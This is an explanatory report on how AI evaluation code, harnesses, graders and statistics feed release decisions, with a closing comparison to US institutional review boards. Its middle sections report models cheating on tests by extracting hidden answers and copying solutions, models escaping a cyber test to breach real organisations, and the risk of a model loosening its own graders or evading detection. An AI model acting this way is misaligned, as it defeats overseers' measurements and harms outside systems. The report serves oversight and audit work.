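# Independent Review of the Evaluation Code and Results Behind AI Release Decisions

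## What evaluation code does and how its results reach a release decision

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff run structured tests, called evaluations, to find out what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Some evaluations measure skills that could do great harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a virus. Others put the model in a situation where it could break a rule and record whether it does. The largest developers have published policies that set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. The release decision, whether to make a model available inside the company or to the public, therefore depends in part on evaluation results.

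Evaluation code is all the software that turns a model and a set of tasks into a reported score, and AI companies write and run much of it themselves. At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Outsiders now do more testing. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Frontier Design and METR (a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do) all tested Anthropic's newest model before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business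 Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, published the same month.

An outsider who tests a model on their own tasks learns something about the model but does not examine the company's code. In this report, an outside reviewer is a person or body outside the company that checks its evaluation code, results or conclusions.

### From a task to a score

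On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released the AI models Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They are the same underlying model with two sets of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also published a system card, a document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. In a section on how much AI is speeding up AI development, Anthropic estimated that its models were improving at 1.88 times the earlier pace, below its threshold of 2 times. The Substack writer thezvi quotes this estimate in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

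The figure is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI built the original index to place many models on one scale by combining their results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that different models attempt. Anthropic's staff must therefore first choose which tasks to include. Outsiders can often look up the tasks in a public benchmark, but a private one may have only a one-line description. For instance, METR's comments on Mythos 5.2 mention an internal benchmark of research tasks that represent about a month of unpublished academic work. From this, a reader can learn roughly how much work the tasks involve but not what they require.

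The next component is the harness, the program that gives the model its tasks, tools and limits and records what it does. The company's engineers decide whether the model may run code or search the web, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. They also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, the attempt to get a model's best performance in a test through prompts, tools or extra training. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Outsiders usually get a short description of the settings, which makes it hard to compare companies' results. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that laboratories reporting the same benchmark may differ in the version, tools or settings they use.

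The company also chooses which checkpoint (a version of the model saved during or after training) to test, and it may not be the one released. METR examined an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and thezvi quotes a statement that this version was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released. Sometimes the difference is deliberate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the result of a test of covert influence campaigns run on a variant of Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. The variant had reduced safety training so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The public usually cannot obtain the tested checkpoint and sees only the model's name and perhaps a note on the variant.

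As the model works, the harness writes a transcript, the full record of one attempt at one task. Readers can use transcripts to tell whether the model itself failed or its tools broke. Company staff decide which transcripts to read and which to publish, and outsiders normally see a few excerpts.

The grader then marks each attempt as passed or failed. It may be a program that runs automatic checks, a second model with a written marking guide, or a person. Some tasks need a finer mark. In a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, human graders scored plans that teams of experts had produced with the model's help, and no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The company chooses the graders and approves the marking guide. The public generally sees the average or the best mark, with a sentence or two on the method.

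Analysis scripts turn the marks into the aggregate score. For many benchmarks this is simply the share of tasks passed. The 1.88 took more steps. The marks give each model a score on each benchmark, the benchmark scores give each model one value on the index, and a line through those values over time gives a rate of improvement. The acceleration is the ratio of two such rates:

acceleration = (index points gained per year after the break) ÷ (index points gained per year before it)

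If models gained 10 points a year before a break and 19 a year after it (invented figures), the acceleration would be 1.9. An analyst has to choose where the break falls and which models to include, and the result depends considerably on those choices. METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's data in the autumn of 2026 and put the break at October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier given 1.7 in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its figure was higher because it had included newer, unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed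 the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

An analyst can therefore move the result from above 2 to below it, or the reverse, without changing any task, transcript or mark. Outsiders see the final figure, often with an interval, but seldom see the scripts.

### From the score to the decision

Anthropic wrote the threshold itself, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and can rewrite it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the company's written argument that the risk from its models is acceptable, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons on its contents page. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains the research threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Outsiders can read a threshold's wording but can less easily tell what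 result would count as crossing it, a complaint thezvi makes about the biological threshold.

The estimate of 1.88 was close to 2, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the fits gave 2 or more. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. thezvi objects that nobody can rule out a factor of 2 from those numbers, which is correct if we consider only the index.

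But the index includes acceleration that AI did not cause, which the threshold excludes. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic described the threshold as a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Since the overall pace was 1.88 times the old one, the AI-driven pace would be about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.88). This slightly helps Anthropic's case. However, METR stressed how uncertain the 80% was and thought the overall acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

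A day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, to state that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies where the company would "observe or expect" the acceleration, and Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The two positions are compatible, but someone who read only the system card would have had a different idea of where the company stood.

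The company decides whether to release a model, and it can also add safeguards or limit who gets access. Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to all users with strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and kept the more permissive Mythos 5.2 for organisations that apply for access. A company may also release a model that has crossed a threshold. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 level) but not with new ones (CB-2), and released it with expanded biological safeguards.

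The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include large AI developers, describes this as a two-stage process. Staff first test whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards, test those, and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders see the conclusion and the reasons the company chooses to give, but not normally the internal discussion, although the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a section where Anthropic discusses "evaluation integrity under time pressure".

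### Three questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who doubts the 1.88 could be doubting any of three things:

1. Did the code do what the company says it did?
2. Does the score measure the danger it stands for?
3. Does the conclusion follow from the score?

The Frontier Model Forum has a method for each. For the code, it proposes "replication testing", in which an assessor reruns the company's evaluation with the same prompts and scoring. The more exact word is reproduction, which means running the original code on the original data to check the reported result. Replication is better kept for testing the same claim with new code, new data or both. A successful reproduction shows that the company reported what its code produced, but a mistake in the code will usually produce the same wrong result again, so the reviewer also has to read the code.

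The Forum proposes a methodology review for the second question. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology and give little evidence of the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may reward skill at puzzles. The index behind the 1.88 has a similar weakness. METR warned that it might overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to mark.

The third question calls for a holistic review, which traces the argument from evidence to conclusion. METR (2026) did something close to this for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the report's argument relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, which it could do without any code.

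Good answers to the second and third questions cannot replace an answer to the first, because a sensible test and a careful argument can both depend on a number that a faulty script produced. The Forum concedes that a methodology review cannot catch implementation errors, and that the documents in a holistic review describe the intended design rather than the system in operation.

### Why public documents seldom answer the first question

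To reproduce a score, an assessor needs nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the marking guide. The Frontier Model Forum admits that this is often difficult. Companies may withhold the material because it could expose trade secrets or dangerous capabilities, and because test questions lose their value once they leak into training data. A model may also answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so a small difference between the assessor's score and the company's is weak evidence of an error, even when the assessor has all the material.

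A system card contains the code's output and a description of the method. An outsider can check whether the figures agree with one another, and sometimes whether they agree with a public leaderboard. The leaderboard is of limited use for checking the 1.88 because Anthropic calculates the AECI with an internal fork of Epoch's index, as the company clarified in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders cannot fully check risk reports either. METR observed that the February report "relies substantially on non-public evidence", including internal test suites for AI research.

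Private documents can considerably change a reader's understanding of a public report. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but admitted that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR, working from figures in the private version, calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

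The public cannot easily check METR's work in turn. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

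Reading private documents is also less thorough than examining code. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. METR's 11-week assessment went further by using internal data and staff interviews, but Lorica notes that METR had no unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. A company's evaluation code produces the benchmark scores it hands over, so a reviewer who starts from those scores has to trust the harness and the grader. An embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside a company with access to internal systems, would be better placed to examine both. Anthropic has promised to admit such evaluators, and McCandlish described that commitment as separate from METR's assessment.

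## How evaluation code and results go wrong

In 2026, AI companies and the organisations that build their benchmarks disclosed faults in their own evaluations. Some were in the tasks, others were in the harness or the statistics, and one allowed models to break into real organisations' computers. Most disclosures came from people rechecking their own work, so the record is incomplete. Outsiders cannot tell how many faults remain in private evaluations that no one has audited.

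A fault is most serious when it affects a threshold, because a company may then release a model with too few safeguards. Other faults change only the headline score a company quotes when it launches a model.

### Tasks and graders

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Each task comes from a real bug report in an open-source project, such as Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes its own fix. An attempt passes only if the fix passes every test in a set that the model cannot see.

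OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the benchmark in August 2024. This kind of test was relevant to its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, which had a "Medium" risk threshold for model autonomy. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes autonomous software engineering as a key component of that risk level.

When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, it had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove bad ones, then settled on 500. Many bad tasks survived anyway, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). For a new audit, staff took 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description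 did not give. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the remaining room for improvement may have consisted of faulty tasks, so someone who saw scores level off might have wrongly concluded that the models were reaching their limits. The auditors did not review the other 362 tasks, so the number of faulty ones could be higher.

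OpenAI also found a problem that raised scores. The bug reports and repairs are public, so they end up in training data, and a model may reproduce an answer from there instead of working it out. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of Django had introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best published score over the previous six months. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of the original repairs or task descriptions.

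OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. The other 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny.

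Some of the broken tasks are too easy because weak tests let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers thought this was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks in the benchmark were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The total doesn't show whether it did so through weak tests, memory or good guesses.

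Both SWE-bench faults had some bearing on safety thresholds, since OpenAI uses such results for decisions under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not name a decision that the faults changed. Tests that reject correct fixes are the more dangerous fault here, because they make a model look less capable than it is. Weak tests and memorised answers make it look more capable, so it is unclear whether the results overstated or understated capability overall.

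Epoch AI found errors on a similar scale in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it had built with funding from OpenAI. The problems typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Human reviewers then checked the set, and Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. In the hardest tier, it corrected or removed 19 of the original 50.

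Scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts. Earlier comparisons between models were therefore roughly right, but the old scores understated the share of such problems that models could solve. The errors affected a headline score, and Epoch does not connect them with any company's threshold.

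### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses the conversation when it gets too long to fit. The two best scores came from different effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the score with the adapter was still 98.6%. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter.

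OpenAI's engineers had noticed the effect in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. They read some of its attempts and saw that it was working out each game afresh at every move. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, and once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra later showed the same effect.

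Neither harness had a bug. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The error was comparing a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, took the first figure from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW had printed that comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

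This choice affected only a headline score, but in a test of hacking or biological skills, it could affect whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold. A company that tested its model with a harness that doesn't retain earlier context would underestimate what customers could do with the model in a better harness.

### The test environment

In a cybersecurity evaluation, a model tries to break into computers that the testers have set up for it, and the testers must make sure it cannot reach anyone else's. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then decided to look for similar cases in its own records.

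Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from within a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) attributes this to a misconfigured test. The three models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype, behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real.

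Outsiders' systems were damaged whether or not any score or threshold was right. But the fault also matters for the scores, because a model that leaves the practice network is no longer doing the task the testers designed.

A reviewer who checked only the scores would probably have missed the three incidents. Anthropic had to review 141,006 evaluation runs, according to Fortune (2026), and three incidents among that many would hardly change an average. The evidence was in the transcripts, and Anthropic began this review only after a competitor disclosed a breach.

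### Model conduct

A model can also spoil a measurement by cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in an early submission, and the code revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

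METR then had to decide how to mark these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures is reasonable, since an attempt that steals the answer doesn't show that the model could have found it. But the rule makes a model look weaker than it is when the model cheats on a task it could have solved honestly. Leaving out these attempts avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also thought that the prompts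 and the wording of the tasks could influence how often a model cheats, so the testers may be partly responsible.

METR judged that Sol had not reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Because the time horizon was so uncertain, METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on results from the company under review.

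METR could only correct for the cheating it detected. It observed that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment, and warned that if later models appear to misbehave less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

Cheating also undermined SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark before OpenAI's audit. Artificial Analysis had found that some models copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code.

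### Statistics

METR also found a mistake in its own analysis. To estimate a time horizon, it gives a model about 230 tasks of different lengths, marks each attempt as passed or failed, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours. If β is 0.6 instead, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

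The script was supposed to choose the h and β that best matched the results. As METR (2026) explained in March, it also contained a penalty on large values of β, a common technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, this raised the estimate of h. These models pass most of the shorter tasks, and METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to show where they stop succeeding, so a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

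METR made the penalty negligible on 3 March 2026. This correction lowered a headline figure, the time horizons of recent models, by up to 20%. METR does not name any release decision that relied on the old figures.

An outside reviewer who reran the script on the same data would have gotten the same wrong figures. To find the mistake, they would have had to compare the code with METR's written description of the method, or run it on invented results whose correct answer they already knew.

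The mistake was small compared with the other uncertainties. Alexander Barry, who wrote the March analysis for METR, tried several other reasonable curves, and these lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The standard curve can also give a model a lower estimate when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When Barry changed its results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to allow for failures on easy tasks.

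The choice of tasks had a larger effect. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Barry suspected that the drop came from a handful of tasks that happened to suit the model. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the lengths of the rest. The published confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it, and most of Barry's alternative estimates fell inside them.

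### Reporting

Even a correct score can mislead if the company changes its method between models. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave it three tools. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed one tool and turned the model's extended reasoning off. It averaged the score over 5 trials for Opus 4.5, over 25 trials with reasoning turned on for Opus 4.6, and over 5 trials for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards and averaged o3-mini's score over 4 trials. Google averaged over 10 trials for Gemini 3.

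Suppose a model passes 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks. Its score on the full set would be 76.3% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 80.9% if it passed them all. That 4.6-point range is about three-quarters the size of the six-point improvement the whole industry had made in the half year before OpenAI's audit.

The number of trials matters less, because more trials make an average steadier but do not push it up or down. Going from 5 to 25 trials cuts the average's random variation by a little more than half. Choosing the number after seeing the results would be a problem, and a reader of the system card cannot rule out that the company did so. But the number can also change for innocent reasons, such as a run that crashes shortly before a launch.

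Turning reasoning on or removing a tool changes what the model can do. If a score rises after such a change, part of the rise may come from the new settings.

These practices are common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score, such as the prompt format or output limit. Where a developer and an outside organisation had both reported a result, the outside organisations gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. Only one party had published a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

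The inconsistent reporting on SWE-bench Verified affected headline scores, but a company could mislead itself in the same way by comparing a new model's result on a dangerous task with an older model's result from a different set-up.

### When the tested model works on its own evaluation

AI companies now use their models for much of their programming, including the code that tests those models. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic staff used the model, through the programming tool Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations and to analyse results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) could use such access to influence its own measurements.

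Anthropic described this as a risk, not as something that had happened. But the evaluation could go wrong even if the model had no hidden aims. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for bugs in METR's test environment to pass, and a model with permission to edit the code would not need a bug. If asked to repair a failing test, it might loosen the grader so that more attempts pass. If the same code runs the tests for a threshold, this error could affect a release decision.

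The model that checks a benchmark's tasks may be closely related to the model being tested. The agents in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro ran on Codex, OpenAI's own programming system. They could run tests and search a project's files far faster than a person, but the engineers counted 49 more tasks as broken and more often found several problems in the same task. An auditor who relied on the agents alone would have left those tasks in the benchmark.

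### A check for each fault

To carry out most of the checks below, a reviewer needs the code, the transcripts or the results for individual tasks.

| Fault | What it affected | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct fixes (SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro) | Headline scores, and evidence that OpenAI uses for its thresholds | Engineers write several different correct fixes and run the tests on each |
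| Tests accept incomplete fixes (SWE-Bench Pro) | The same | Submit fixes that are incomplete on purpose and confirm that they fail |
| Models remember published solutions (SWE-bench Verified) | The same | Ask the model to recite the solution, and compare its scores on public and private tasks |
| Errors in the problems (FrontierMath) | Headline score | A second mathematician solves each problem without seeing the stored answer |
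| Scores from different harnesses (ARC-AGI-3) | Headline score | Run each model on both harnesses and label the results |
| Cyber test connected to the internet (Anthropic) | Real organisations' systems | Try to reach an outside address from within the test before it starts, then search the transcripts afterwards |
| Model cheats (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Evidence about OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement | Read the transcripts of passed attempts and report the result under each marking rule |
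| Unintended penalty in the analysis script (METR) | Headline figure | Run the script on invented data with a known time horizon |
| Changing tasks, tools and trials (SWE-bench Verified) | Headline scores | Recalculate from the results for each task, using the same tasks and settings for every model |
| Model debugs its own evaluation code (Claude Opus 4.6) | Potentially both; Anthropic described a risk, not an error | A person reviews every change the model made and reruns attempts whose correct marks are already known |

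## How institutional review boards approve and stop research on people

Under US law, most researchers who experiment on people must first get approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people that reads the plan for a study, decides whether it may begin, and can stop it later. An AI company, by contrast, can refuse to show its evaluation code to an outside reviewer, and it can release a model whatever the reviewer concludes.

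Institutional review boards (IRBs) are a useful model for AI evaluations because they can block research. However, they do not normally check code, and nobody has measured how well they protect people.

### Where a board gets its power

In 1932, the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute began a study of syphilis that enrolled hundreds of African American men, some of whom had the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) by its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Act required institutions that applied for federal health research money to set up review boards. It also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out three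 principles: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice in who bears the burdens of research.

Two sets of federal rules now apply these principles. The Common Rule (title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations) covers research that participating federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules (title 21, part 56) for studies of the products it regulates, such as drugs and medical devices.

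The federal government enforces the Common Rule mainly through research funding. An institution that wants federal funds for research on people must file an assurance, a written promise to follow the rule. It must then certify that a board has approved each study that needs review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* forbids researchers to begin before the funding agency has this certification. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), can restrict or suspend an assurance, which threatens all of the institution's federally funded research on people, not just the study at fault.

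The FDA's rules apply no matter who pays for the study. The agency may disregard data from a trial that no board approved, and a company normally needs trial data to sell a new drug. A company that skipped board review could therefore spend years on a trial and be unable to use the results.

Some research falls outside both sets of rules. For example, a privately funded study of a new surgical technique may not need a board's approval under federal law. The institution may still require approval, since many institutions voluntarily apply the Common Rule to research that the government does not fund.

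### From submission to decision

A board must include a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. One person may fill more than one of these roles. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflicting interest, although some with industry ties have voted anyway.

The investigator submits a protocol, the written plan for the study, and the consent form that participants will sign. The board may also ask for documents such as the investigator's CV and medical licence. How closely it examines the study depends mainly on the risk to participants.

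| Route | Typical study | Who decides | Yearly re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Anonymous survey | Someone at the institution who knows the rules, preferably not the investigator | No |
| Expedited | Study with minimal risk, of a type on a federal list | One or more experienced board members | Generally not under the Common Rule, but yes under the FDA's rules |
| Full board | Study with more than minimal risk, such as a trial of a new drug | A majority of the members present at a meeting | Yes, while the research continues |

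Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than what people face in daily life or in a routine medical examination. A full-board meeting requires more than half of the members to be present, including at least one non-scientist.

A reviewer on the expedited route can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020). This prevents a single reviewer from rejecting a study while letting the board deal quickly with simple cases.

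Section 46.111 of the Common Rule lists what a board must find before it approves a study:

- The researchers have minimised the risks to participants.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge.
- The selection of participants is fair.
- The researchers will seek informed consent and document it, unless the rules allow an exception.
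- Where appropriate, the researchers will monitor the data to keep participants safe.
- The plan protects participants' privacy and the confidentiality of their data.
- People who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children and prisoners, have extra safeguards.

Under the same section, the board weighs the risks to participants from the study itself. It should not count the long-range effects of applying the study's findings, such as an effect on public policy.

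If the study does not meet the requirements for approval, the board can require changes or refuse it. It must give its reasons for a refusal in writing and let the investigator respond. Once a study is under way, the investigator needs the board's approval before changing the plan, unless the change removes an immediate danger to participants. The board can suspend or end its approval if researchers break the board's conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

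The institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but section 46.112 forbids them to approve a study without the board's approval. A university president who wants a large grant therefore cannot overrule the board's refusal, but could still put pressure on its members, since the university often employs them.

### What a board does not check

The criterion on minimising risk refers to "sound research design", because a badly designed study can put people at risk without producing useful knowledge. A board therefore has reason to ask whether a trial has enough participants or a suitable comparison group. It does not have to judge every other aspect of the science, which institutions often leave to a separate scientific committee. Some university boards also try to improve the design, which GAO lists among the possible reasons they take longer.

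*Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a policy brief from the philanthropic funder Arnold Ventures, recommends that Congress require boards to assess the scientific validity of clinical trials. Boards would still be reviewing the plan for a trial. They do not normally inspect the code that analyses the data or check that the published result is correct.

Later reviews do little to fill this gap. Most of the 11 organisations that GAO interviewed about their boards conducted site visits, during which staff may read participants' files and signed consent forms and interview the researchers. GAO does not describe anyone rerunning an analysis. Under the Common Rule, yearly review generally stops once only data analysis remains, so the board may no longer be reviewing the study when errors in the analysis code start to matter. A trial may also depend on an earlier analysis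 that was wrong, as cancer trials at Duke University did.

### One fake study, three boards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested the review board system in 2008 and 2009 using a fictitious review board, a fictitious medical device company and a fictitious device. Kutz, GAO's head of special investigations, reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research* (2009).

GAO registered the fake board with HHS through an online form. The board's officials were made up, and its only address was a mailbox. GAO advertised it as "HHS approved" and promised "Fast Approval!" A real company then sent the board a study that involved invasive surgery and asked it to approve one of the company's clinics as a new test site. The study was privately funded and did not involve an FDA-regulated product, so the fake board could have approved the site without registering with anyone.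 Five other companies enquired.

Next, the invented device company applied for an assurance and named the fake board as its reviewer. HHS approved the application. At the time, HHS received about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and three employees handled them all. Officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information was true, and that more checking would not be worthwhile even with more staff. They expected to catch false claims when a company applied for funding. But an assurance could help a fraudulent company before then. One of the real boards that GAO approached said that the assurance number on the company's website made the company look credible.

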